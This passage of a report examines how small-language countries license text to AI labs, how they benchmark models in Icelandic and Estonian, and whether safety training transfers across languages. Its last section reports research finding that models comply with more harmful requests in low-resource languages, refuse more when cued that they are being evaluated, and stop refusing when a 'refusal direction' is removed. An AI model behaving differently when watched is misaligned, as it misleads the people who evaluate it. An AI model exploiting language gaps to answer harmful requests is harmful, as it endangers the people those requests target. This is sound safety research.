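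The other exception covers everyone else, including commercial labs, but rights holders can opt out. For online material, they must do so in a machine-readable way. In Estonia, for example, the *Text and data mining reservation* of ENL, a body representing actors, forbids developers from training AI on the actors' performances without a licence, except for scientific research.

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the model's training content. The Act does not give authors a new right to payment, and an opt-out does not remove a text from a model already trained on it.

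Courts are still working out how copyright exceptions apply to AI training data. In a German case about LAION, a non-profit that published a dataset of more than five billion image links with captions, two courts accepted that the research exception applied but differed on what counts as a valid opt-out. According to Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the lower court suggested that a notice in ordinary language might be enough if software could detect it, but the appeal court said that a machine must be able to interpret it. The appeal court also limited its reasoning to the preparation of data and did not address whether the exception covers training a generative model. In another case, which the music rights organisation GEMA brought against OpenAI, a court found unlawful copying where protected works reappeared in a model's output.

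The research exception permits copying, but a country that wants to supply labs also needs the right to share the results. Nisu and Eessalu (2025), in *Keeleandmed* ("Language data"), list the limits on such sharing as an open question, along with who counts as a research institution. A language institute may therefore hold a novel lawfully without having the right to pass it on to Meta. A study by Nele Nisu and Aleksei Kelli found EU privacy rules relatively flexible for AI research and copyright rules much less so, according to Daily Baltic's *EU copyright rules complicate AI development, researchers say* (2026).

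In May 2026, Meta lost an argument at the Court of Justice of the European Union over Italian rules on payment for online use of the press. The ruling, summarised in the court's *Liikmesriigid võivad ette näha, et ajakirjandusväljaannete kirjastajatel on õigus õiglasele tasule* (2026), allows member states to give press publishers a right to fair payment when they let online services use their publications. The case was not about AI training, but a small country could use the same principle in its own law on licensing news.

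### Estonia's corpus and Meta

The University of Tartu began collecting text for the Estonian corpus in 1998. The corpus held fewer than 0.6 billion words in 2013, 1.1 billion in 2017, 2.4 billion in 2021 and 3.8 billion in 2023, according to Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik in *Small Languages, Big Models*. About 60% of it comes from the media. The rest includes EU legislation, forum comments, academic papers and fiction.

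Nobody seems to know who owns the corpus. Tavast said that his institute manages it but does not own it, and that any restrictions on a text still apply when it is included. Yet Pakosta's *Tehisaru võimekuse arendamisest eesti keele ja kultuuri alal* ("On developing AI capability in Estonian language and culture") lists the corpus under CC BY 4.0, a standard licence that allows commercial reuse with credit. An institute can license only the rights it holds, so the licence gave a lab less legal certainty than CC BY 4.0 normally would.

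In February 2025, Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs announced that it would make almost 4 billion words available to Meta, which it called the second AI developer to receive access. That evening the ministry changed the headline of its press release to say only that Meta was interested, a change recorded in ERR's *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*. It also told the newspaper Postimees that there was no separate deal. However, according to slides by Liisa Pakosta, the minister at the time, Meta got access to the whole corpus, including the fiction for research purposes.

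Pakosta argued that the constitution obliges the state to preserve Estonian and that the language will survive only if AI can use it and understand the culture. When an interviewer asked what Meta would pay, she said the point was instead to have the company build Estonian into all its applications, which would take work on Meta's side.

Her cabinet colleagues were less keen, according to ERR's *Ministers rule out giving Estonian content to AI companies for free*. Prime Minister Kristen Michal, who had met newspaper editors the day before, said the media's archives should not go to the first person who asked. The culture minister, Heidy Purga, complained that Meta did business in Estonia without paying taxes. Andres Jõesaar, an adviser at her ministry, was willing to consider sharing a corpus of words but objected to giving away articles, books and films. He thought the future of Estonian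 depended on Estonia's ability to build its own models. The trade body News Media Europe asked Pakosta to reconsider, or at least to wait until publishers had agreed on terms.

The quarrel was partly about what Estonia was offering. Pakosta also wanted to share the broadcaster's archive, a separate collection that was still under discussion. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, supported opening the corpus once the legal problems were solved, and believed large AI systems did not yet have access to it. But the AI entrepreneur Indrek Seppo, quoted in Estonian World's *Estonia's AI gamble*, said the data had been freely available for years.

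Tavast replied that Meta had no special access because the terms were the same for everyone. The state had no mechanism for selling the data, and Estonia kept its copy. His institute would have preferred to support local developers. But it had spent years trying to persuade Meta to accept the corpus, because Estonians could use Meta's open models in return. He also thought the big labs had probably processed much more Estonian text than the corpus contained.

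If he was right, the release would bring less of both the harm its critics feared and the benefit Pakosta wanted. The 4 billion words would improve a model only modestly if the lab had already collected most of them. Every word in the corpus had grammatical labels, which raw web text lacks, but Tavast acknowledged that large language models can now learn without them.

The quarrel made newspaper archives harder for ordinary readers to use. According to Pakosta's slides, media companies had so far blocked only particular firms from mining their sites, such as the Russian company Yandex. That spring, three leading media groups told the National Library to exclude their texts from all data mining except mining for science. Many of their back issues were then no longer publicly viewable on the library's website. Õhtuleht, for instance, closed its issues from 2000 onward, and readers now have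 to visit an authorised library workstation to see them in the archive.

Pakosta later conceded that the state should have settled the legal basis more clearly when the institute began its work about 13 years earlier. ERR's *Ministry mulling amendment to give AI access to public data in Estonian* describes her plan to let AI read all public texts that carry no opt-out mark. The change, still in preparation in January 2026, would help with blogs and public websites but much less with news after the publishers' decision.

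### What copyrighted text adds to a Norwegian model

Norway tried to find out how much copyrighted text was worth before deciding whether to pay for it. Rights holders had complained to the government in late 2023, and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting experiment.

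The researchers prepared a base collection of 40 billion words, which excluded books and newspapers that publishers control, and an extended collection of 82 billion words. The extended collection added 26 billion words of protected text. Most of the other 16 billion words it added were in foreign languages, which the team included to keep the balance between languages the same.

They then trained four models with 7 billion parameters each. They trained two from scratch, one on each collection, and started the other two from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Each model processed about 256 billion tokens, equal to roughly three passes through the base collection or two through the extended one. To compare kinds of text, they also trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on each of nine selections of protected material. They tested the models on 28 tasks, including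 translation, summarising, reading comprehension and knowledge of Norway.

| Protected text added | Words (billions) | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, in the extended model | 26.1 | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
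| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone brought nearly the whole gain. The comparison with the base model is slightly unfair because that model did not get 10,000 extra steps on ordinary text, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training. This does not affect the ranking of newspapers above nonfiction and fiction, since each selection got the same number of steps.

The result for fiction is a poor reason not to pay novelists, because the model trained on fiction wrote more varied text and the tests hardly measured storytelling or descriptive writing. The researchers asked for better tests of what fiction contributes.

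The models that started from Mistral are more relevant to a country thinking of supplying a lab. Adding the protected text made very little difference to them, and the researchers had not established whether that difference was statistically significant. They suggest that a model with so much earlier training gains little from more text, or that Mistral had already been trained on similar material. Further training on about 5,000 written instructions and answers also narrowed the gap between the base and extended models. A frontier model is much larger and may learn more from new text, so these results are only a rough guide to how much Norwegian newspapers would improve GPT or Claude.

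The experiment also showed that rights holders can dispute permissions after models have been trained. The team had planned to release the base models and thought existing agreements allowed this, but some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of those agreements after seeing the results. The researchers had to remove about a billion words of newspaper text and train replacement models, which performed about as well.

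### Permissive, paid and community-controlled licences

Iceland publishes its corpora under permissive licences so that a lab can use them without negotiating. Each condition gives a company another reason not to bother with a small language. The drawback is that the country cannot choose who uses them or ask for anything later.

A conditional licence allows only some uses. The University of Tartu's 182-million-word newspaper corpus, listed in CLARIN's *Eesti ajakirjanduse korpus* (2026), is licensed only for academic, non-commercial work. Lithuania also shares its language data selectively, mainly with projects that serve the state.

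Norway has gone further by paying for text. Under the *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) with Kopinor, which licenses works on behalf of authors and publishers, the National Library can train models on newspaper text for 45 million kroner a year, adjusted for inflation. The agreement was signed in December 2025. If official approval is granted, Norway's extended collective licensing system will allow the agreement to cover publications by rights holders Kopinor does not represent, so the library won't have to track down every writer. Using the experiment's 9 billion newspaper words as a rough guide, the price is about one krone a year for every 200 words.

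The agreement leaves out books, magazines and pictures. It also excludes the most recent year of news, which protects the part of a newspaper that people are most likely to pay for. Publishers can withdraw material from future training. The library can give away the finished models but not the text, so OpenAI or Google would need its own agreement with the rights holders. Norway has therefore paid for better national models without directly improving the foreign ones that many of its people use.

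Licence conditions also apply to the models. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) allows commercial use but forbids users from deliberately recreating training texts or running a service that mainly replaces the newspapers. The same terms apply to models trained to imitate the original models. The library must look for breaches and can end a user's licence, though breaches by someone running a model privately would be hard to detect.

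Māori organisations in New Zealand have the strongest case for keeping control of language data within the community. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, organised the recording and labelling of 300 hours of speech in 10 days in 2018. Companies then tried to obtain the data, but Te Hiku refused. In Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Te Hiku representative Peter-Lucas Jones recalled that Māori had been beaten for speaking their language and said that companies now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service".

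Te Hiku Media wrote its own licence around *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. People who share recordings through its pronunciation app make Te Hiku the guardian of the data. Outsiders may not use the software behind the app for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own Māori corpora, according to Kukutai (2024). Te Hiku argues in the *Kaitiakitanga License* that simply opening its tools and data would let Māori be colonised again, digitally. Other research projects have adopted the licence's terms, including *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022), which consulted Te Hiku.

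The argument is partly about money and partly about who shapes the language. A company with no connection to Māori could release a speech tool that pronounces the language poorly, and learners might copy its mistakes. Estonia's government can at least claim to speak for most Estonian speakers, but Māori have good historical reasons not to let either the state or a company decide for them.

Under guardianship, the community has to pay for tools that a company might have supplied free, and its licence does not stop labs from getting Māori data elsewhere. A supporter of a new Māori-run storage network complains in National Indigenous Times' *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* that large AI models already answer in Māori.

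| | Permissive | Paid and conditional | Community-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Icelandic corpora | Norwegian newspapers | Te Hiku's recordings |
| Who can train on the data | Anyone | The National Library and Norwegian universities it admits for research | People the community approves |
| What the owners get | Better support for the language, if labs use the data | 45 million kroner a year | A say in every later use |
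| Main weakness | No control after release | No direct benefit to foreign models | The community must build or fund its own tools |

### Whether free release gives bargaining power away

Critics in Estonia feared that if the country gave away its text, it would have nothing left to trade. Pakosta and Tavast thought that withholding the text would only leave Estonians with worse models.

For ordinary written text, the evidence supports Pakosta and Tavast's view of bargaining power. A company that has to be persuaded for years to accept a free corpus is unlikely to pay for it. Norway's publishers did get paid, but by a government that wanted to train models lawfully and had promised to protect its writers, so their success does not show that a foreign lab would pay too.

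The same evidence also suggests that free release has smaller benefits. If labs already hold most of the text, or if it adds little to a well-trained model, withholding it does not make the model much worse. Neither Estonia nor Meta has published a comparison of a model's Estonian with and without the corpus. Such a comparison would be better evidence than the arguments made in the 2025 debate.

Labs have more reason to negotiate for scarcer data. Companies went to Te Hiku, for example, because hundreds of hours of labelled Māori speech were hard to find elsewhere. Unpublished manuscripts, paywalled archives and dialect recordings could have similar value. A sensible compromise is to release freely what labs can already collect from the web and negotiate over the rest. The state can give away its own reports, but giving away newspapers weakens the publishers' bargaining power.

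Dataset owners in EU countries can also license their data, and charge for it, through the Common European Language Data Space, an EU-funded marketplace. It was still being tested in June 2025, when *Country Workshop Estonia* (Vasiļjevs, 2025) reported 15 test installations of its software and the first trial exchanges of data. The marketplace does not check quality, so sellers need to describe their text well enough for buyers to judge it.

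### Release and upkeep

A corpus needs maintenance after its release because new words appear, laws change, and people ask for their texts to be removed. The Norwegian agreement has a useful removal procedure. Rights holders can list articles that break privacy law, defame someone or infringe copyright, and the library must check the list every three months, delete the items from the corpus and keep a record.

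Estonia shows why a country should do this work before it shares any data. Its corpus contains personal data, and according to Pakosta's slides, the government still needed to analyse the legal basis for processing it. The same slides already list Meta among the recipients. The institute had only begun to put safeguards in place, including appointing a data protection specialist.

Documents are much easier to remove if each one has a permanent identifier, a source, a date and a note of its licence from the start. The institute could then produce one version of the dataset for researchers and another for commercial labs, and tell both which documents to delete when a publisher withdraws permission.

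## Measuring how well a model knows the language and the country

A country that has given a lab billions of words can use a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, to check whether the model's command of the language has improved. The lab can use it to decide what to fix next. According to Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, the benchmarks Iceland supplied guided OpenAI's developers and showed that the GPT models improved gradually with each update.

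### Building a test that a lab will run

A lab tests many versions of each model, and few of its staff can read Icelandic or Estonian, so the lab is most likely to use a test that a program can run and mark without a speaker's help.

In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) describe how they built such tests. For one, they scanned 400 cards from an Estonian quiz game, converted the images to text, used a language model to sort the text into questions and answers, and corrected the errors. They then wrote instructions for a standard testing program on how to present each question, find the answer in the tested model's reply and score it. One question asks on which of four islands the Nargen Opera usually gives its concerts. The model replies with a letter, so scoring the answer requires no knowledge of Estonian.

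It helps to test grammar, comprehension, natural style and knowledge of the country separately, because a model can be good at one and poor at another. Müürileht's *Eesti kultuur globaalpläusti ajastul* (2026) describes a problem that a grammar test would not have revealed. A man asked an Estonian library for a book he had heard of from ChatGPT, and a search of the catalogue, the shelves and foreign databases found no trace of it.

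### Translated questions and local ones

The cheapest way to get a test is to machine-translate an English one. ARC-Challenge, for example, consists of science questions for American schoolchildren, including one about why Nevada gets so little rain. Even a perfect Icelandic translation of that question would test knowledge of Nevada. A model with poor Icelandic could answer it correctly because its training data included English text about Nevada, even though an Icelandic pupil who understood every word could get it wrong.

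People adapting a test can replace foreign names and places with local ones, but a program that does this automatically may create new errors. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) found a question in which Louis Pasteur had become "Louis Guðmundsson", which removed the clue to who he was. Another translated item contained only the Icelandic word for "gases", which appeared 399 times.

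Three linguists marked each item in samples from 12 Icelandic tests as valid, flawed or severely flawed. None of the 250 items from a machine translation of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, was valid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two translations of ARC-Challenge, and 20% of the sampled items were valid in one and 55% in the other. The sample from WinoGrande-IS, which people translated and adapted, had no severely flawed items.

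Tests translated by people still need checking. The Belebele paper says that no machine translation was used for its multilingual reading test, yet one Icelandic answer gives the word for the bird instead of the country Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation anyway.

The linguists knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them harsher, and they did not measure whether the flaws changed the ranking of models. Evidence from larger languages suggests that local tests do give better rankings. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite a study in which scores on a Chinese test had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgements, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated tests. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly.)

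Locally written tests cost more than translated ones, but a country already has some of the material in school exams, quiz games and dictionaries. The Icelandic ministry accepts machine translation if people correct the results where necessary. That is reasonable for a reading test, but a question about Nevada doesn't test knowledge of Iceland, however well it is translated.

### How models score in Icelandic

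Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* ranks models on six tests. The table shows three generations of models, up to the leader in mid-2025.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-IS | Fills a blank using common sense | 52.0 | 85.4 | 92.8 |
| Error detection | Decides whether a sentence contains a grammatical error | 52.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
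| Inflection | Puts 300 adjective–noun pairs into every case, singular and plural | 39.1 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Belebele | Answers questions about a passage | 59.2 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answers translated science questions | 49.5 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| WikiQA-IS | Answers questions about Icelandic history and culture | 15.0 | 38.0 | 52.7 |

Gemini inflected most phrases correctly but scored only about 50% on knowledge of Iceland. It was also much better at producing correct forms than at noticing errors. It scored 71.5% on error detection, a modest result given that guessing would score about 50%. That test has only 200 sentences, so the margin of error is about six points either way, and Gemini's lead over GPT-4o on it could be chance.

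EuroEval, a leaderboard that covered 18 European languages in October 2025, includes Icelandic tests of recognising names, judging sentiment and summarising news. One of its grammar tests takes sentences from a collection made up mostly of parliamentary speeches and damages some of them by deleting or swapping words. The model has to tell the damaged sentences from the originals. Ingimundarson and colleagues found originals, labelled correct, that were interrupted by a note that the Speaker had rung a bell, and damaged sentences that were still good Icelandic. The test's makers had checked a sample of the damaged sentences in Danish, but not in any other language.

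### How models score in Estonian

Lillepalu and Alumäe's suite has seven tests, all from Estonian sources. The table leaves out one, in which models pick out the names of speakers in radio transcripts. The last two columns give a small Llama model's scores before and after extra training in Estonian. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B | With Estonian training |
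|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | 89.7 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| Quiz game, mostly about Estonia | 88.9 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 38.5 | 58.6 |
| Declension | 95.5 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 9.9 | 81.1 |
| Finding a word from its definition | 63.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 13.2 | 32.7 |
| Correcting grammar | 32.1 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 18.9 | 27.5 |
| Summarising radio news | 13.8 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 15.2 |

A single score is not enough. In the Llama columns, extra training raised the declension score by 71 points, the quiz score by 20 and the exam score by only three. The quiz gain makes this a much better result than the Thai and Norwegian adaptations of Llama achieved on their knowledge tests.

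The low scores in the last two rows are partly due to how the tests are scored. In grammar correction, the score for a sentence is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the reference answer. One wrong letter halves the score, and a good alternative correction may score close to zero. The summarising test measures how much of the wording matches a human summary. The adapted Llama scored highest of all the chat models on this test, ahead of far more capable ones, which is a good reason to distrust the measure.

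Newer models are not always better. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82.2 on declension and 63.8 on the quiz, both well below the scores of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Irish, Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that in June Gemini 3 Flash ranked above the larger Gemini 3 Pro, followed by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 fell from second to sixth in a month because four new entrants overtook it. A ministry choosing a chatbot for schools therefore can't rely on a model's English scores, or on last year's test of a different version.

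The Institute of the Estonian Language runs its own leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, with six tests covering idioms, terminology, language advice, trivia, bibliography and resistance to propaganda. A model's overall score is its average on whichever tests it has been given. A model that would score 90, 90 and 30 on three tests would average 70, but if nobody ran the third test it would average 90. The institute publishes the number of tests behind each average, which is worth checking when comparing models.

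### Natural style

A sentence can be grammatical and accurate and still sound odd to a native speaker. The Estonian language columnist Lydia Risberg noticed that chatbots kept using *kuid* for "but", although *aga* is about two and a half times as common in a large corpus. She removed the conjunction from ten sentences and asked three models to supply one, repeating the request three times. *Kuid* was the first choice in 75% of ChatGPT's answers, 84% of Claude's and all of Gemini's, according to Daily Baltic's *AI models overwhelmingly choose Estonia’s “kuid” for “but”* (2026). Ten sentences are too few to rank the models reliably, but a test like this is easy to build and can detect a habit that no grammar checker would flag.

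People can judge longer answers by comparing two models. The University of Tartu's *Help choose the best Estonian-speaking AI* describes a website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names and updates its ranking.

These votes show which answers people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a wrong one. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 186 people to compare dictionary definitions with GPT-5's without telling them which were which, and they tended to prefer GPT-5's. But GPT-5 had invented a meaning for the rare word *sabajas*, which describes something tail-like in shape or movement, defining it as a person who follows others around. Nine participants considered the two definitions equivalent and seven preferred the invented one, according to Daily Baltic's *Users favored GPT-5 definitions in direct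 comparisons* (2026). Public votes are useful for judging style, but checking facts and rare words takes a specialist or a good reference answer.

### Comparing languages

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, plots the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in that language. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses. Languages of rich countries are well represented, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little presence online. The chart measures the supply of text and supports the earlier comparison between Icelandic and Hausa. Despite its title, the publication does not test any models, so it cannot show how well a model learned from that text. The World Bank's longer chapter on the subject, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure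 to Artificial Intelligence*, relies on a 2024 study for the claim that models are less accurate in languages with little presence online.

Other projects test models in many languages. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) covers up to 200. But a plain average over that many languages gives a lab little reason to improve its model in any one small language. Raising a model's Icelandic score from 50 to 90 would add only 0.2 points to an average over 200 languages.

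The Icelandic ministry and its partners proposed a standard score that reflects both the average and the variation between languages, so that a model would have to perform evenly across languages to score well. They did not give a formula, but a simple one would take the average score and subtract the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from that average.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus deviation |
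|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 14.1 | 65.9 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Model 2 after improving in A | 95 | 80 | 80 | 85 | 7.1 | 77.9 |

The first two models have the same average, but the formula gives Model 2 a higher score because it performs equally well in all three languages. The formula is flawed, though, because in the third row Model 2's score falls even though it has improved in one language and got worse in none. A lab could therefore raise its score by making its model worse in English. Publishing each model's lowest language score beside its average would avoid this. The lowest score is 60 for Model 1 and 80 for both versions of Model 2.

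Any combined score also needs tests of equal difficulty in every language. The easiest way to get them is to translate the same questions, which brings back the problem with Nevada. A sensible arrangement would compare languages using carefully translated questions on general subjects, and measure knowledge of each country using separate local tests.

### Easy tests, leaked answers and weak judges

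The ministry wrote that a benchmark should identify areas for improvement, so it has to be hard. By mid-2025, top scores on four of Miðeind's six tests were above 90, which left little room to show further progress. Asking for a written answer makes a test harder. In *Icelandic Math Eval*, a test of competition mathematics, models scored 6.7 percentage points higher on multiple choice than on written answers, which suggests that multiple choice overstates a model's ability. Models scored 81–93% overall but only 43% on the hardest problems, so a set of harder problems would still separate good models from better ones.

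Published tests can also end up in training data. A model that has seen the answers may repeat them without being able to solve a similar problem. A model that can answer 70% of new questions will score 76% if a fifth of the test's answers have leaked and it remembers all of them (20% plus 70% of the remaining 80%). A country that supplied training text might mistake the extra six points for an effect of that text. It can check by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops.

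Written answers are slow to mark, so developers often use an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Miðeind uses GPT-4o to grade WikiQA-IS, although GPT-4o itself scored only 38 on that test. The judge is given a reference answer, which makes grading much easier than answering, but it may still miss a wrong case ending or an unnatural phrase.

Lillepalu and Alumäe tested how closely a model's judgements of Estonian answers match people's. Volunteers compared 12 models' answers to 57 open questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same comparisons. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94, and Claude did not noticeably favour its own answers. This is good evidence that a strong model can rank others in Estonian. But the 12 models differed greatly in quality, and 47 of the questions came from an English test, so the judge may be less reliable when two good models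 differ over a point of Estonian style. Native speakers should regularly grade a sample of the answers the judge grades, to check that it still agrees with them.

Small countries have few people who can do this work. The three linguists who checked the Icelandic tests also co-wrote the paper. They didn't check two datasets because some of the paper's authors had helped create them. They also often disagreed about how serious an error was. Paying outside specialists would help, as would asking teachers, who already know how to write and mark exams.

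### Keeping some questions secret

The simplest protection against leaks is to keep some questions unpublished. A lab cannot train on questions it has never seen, so a higher score on them is more likely to reflect real improvement.

Keeping test questions secret makes errors in them harder to find. Outsiders could find "Louis Guðmundsson" and the 399 gases because the tests were public. A lab that gets a bad score on a secret test may reasonably ask whether the questions were any good. Aedmaa and Uiboaed (2025), who work at the Estonian institute, argue in *Advancing Language Resources* for locally governed tests that anyone can inspect and verify. A test with secret questions cannot fully meet that standard.

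Running a secret test on a commercial model can also expose it, because every question goes to the company's servers. The country therefore needs the company to promise not to store the questions or train on them. The country can keep the correct answers to itself.

A country can get most of the benefits of both publishing a test and keeping it secret by publishing the method, the scoring program and perhaps a third of the questions. Independent native speakers can check the remaining questions under a confidentiality agreement. Each year the institute can retire some questions, publish them for critics to examine, and write replacements. This costs more than writing a test once, and the replacements must be as difficult as the old questions for scores from different years to be comparable.

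## Whether safety training carries over into small languages

The Icelandic and Estonian benchmarks mostly measure grammar, knowledge and style. They don't show whether a model that refuses to help with a fraud in English would also refuse in Icelandic. During post-training, labs train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. Cross-lingual safety transfer is the degree to which this behaviour carries over into other languages. Researchers usually measure it by comparing unsafe-response rates, the share of harmful test requests that a model helps with in each language.

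The worry goes back to 2023, when researchers found that GPT-4 helped with far more harmful requests in languages with little digital text than in widely used ones. Poor transfer of safety training can also hurt people who mean no harm. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. In one of them, an open model from OpenAI, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people.

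### Leading models and small ones

The gap has since nearly closed for many leading models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail, a set of harmful requests from 2023, on 13 models in ten languages and collected 81,900 responses. The unsafe-response rate was 24.5% in the three languages they class as low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). This difference could be due to chance.

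Models varied widely around the average. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's unsafe-response rate was in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones.

| Model | Developer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.0 |
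| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |

The other six models had gaps between −1.5 and +0.7. Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap is 2.8 in their own figures.

Model size explains some of the differences, since EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 have only about 8 billion parameters each. But Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion, had a gap of just 0.7, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, did much worse, so the developer's training choices must matter too. A model with a small gap isn't necessarily safe, because it may be equally unsafe in every language.

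All three low-resource languages have far more speakers than Icelandic. Bengali has more than 200 million, and Swahili and Javanese have tens of millions each.

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compared English with Korean on 1,235 tasks about subjects such as weapons and organised crime. On a 100-point harm scale, the answers of 14 models averaged about 10 points lower in Korean. But the testers had refined the prompts mainly against American models, so the prompts may have become less effective when translated.

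When the researchers instead used plain requests of one or two sentences, the average difference between Korean and English shrank to about one point. Closed models, which people can use but not download, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while open models complied 6 points more often. Some of the extra caution in Korean was over-refusal, since models also refused harmless requests more often.

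### Low unsafe rates that mislead

A model that barely understands a language can look safe in it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini's unsafe-response rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by 7 points and Aya 101's by 35. But Aya 101 scored only 0.28 for comprehension in Yoruba, so it was mostly failing to understand the requests.

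*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Lee et al., 2026) found that some leading systems were more likely to give harmful answers in English than in lower-resource languages, and attributed part of this to weaker models' limited ability.

When a country such as Iceland supplies a lab with text that improves a model's Icelandic, the model becomes more useful to everyone who writes in Icelandic, including someone planning a crime. The rate of unsafe responses could rise if the lab doesn't also check whether the model refuses harmful requests in Icelandic.

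Models may also behave better when the prompt makes clear that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports refusal rates for harmful requests in English and several Indian languages, with different cues about the setting. When the cue suggested ordinary use, Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% of requests in English and 63.8% in Kannada. When the cue identified the setting as an evaluation, the rates were 91.5% and 88.9%. The gap between the two languages shrank from 17 percentage points to less than 3, so an obvious test could miss most of it.

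The direction of the gap also depends on the model. With the ordinary-use cue, Gemma-3-27B refused more often in all five Indian languages than in English. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covered ten African languages, found the more familiar pattern. Models refused few of the unsafe requests in most of the languages, and refused more of the same requests in English.

### The refusal direction

A model processes a request in stages, called layers, and at each layer it represents the request as a long list of numbers. Researchers can run many harmful and harmless requests through a model, average the numbers for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is called the refusal direction. The model tends to refuse requests whose numbers lie far along this direction. Removing it from the model's calculations largely stops refusals, and adding it increases them.

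If harmful requests produced the same refusal direction in a model's activations whatever their language, English safety training should work in every language. According to Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Wang and colleagues came close to this conclusion in 2025, when they found that the English direction worked almost perfectly in other languages. But only one of the 14 languages in their dataset, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource.

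Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in four African languages. They calculated the direction separately for English, *r*(en), and for each other language, *r*(L). The share of the English signal that a language retains is then

100 × (*r*(L) · *r*(en)) / (*r*(en) · *r*(en)),

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. A score of 100% would mean that harmful content moves the model as far along the English direction in that language as it does in English. At 0% it does not move the model along it at all, and a negative score means that it moves the model the other way. For Swahili in Llama, the top of the fraction is 4.73 and the bottom is 17.32, which gives 27%.

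| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Llama's result in Swahili is above 10%. Cultural detail does not explain the loss, because the scores changed by at most about three points when native speakers rewrote the requests with local references and phrasing.

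These figures come from models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study measured the models' internal numbers rather than their answers, so a score of 5% does not mean that a model refuses 5% of harmful requests. The scores in the table also come from a single layer, and may miss a signal that appears at other layers. In another model, Ivanova found that the signal for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, best matched the English signal at layers later than the one she used for English.

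Ivanova also translated harmful requests into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and counted how often Qwen2.5-14B complied, using English and Yoruba for comparison. The last column shows how often the model still complied after she added the English refusal direction to its calculations.

| Language | Native speakers | Complied with harmful requests | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
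| English | 380 million | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 61.5% | – |
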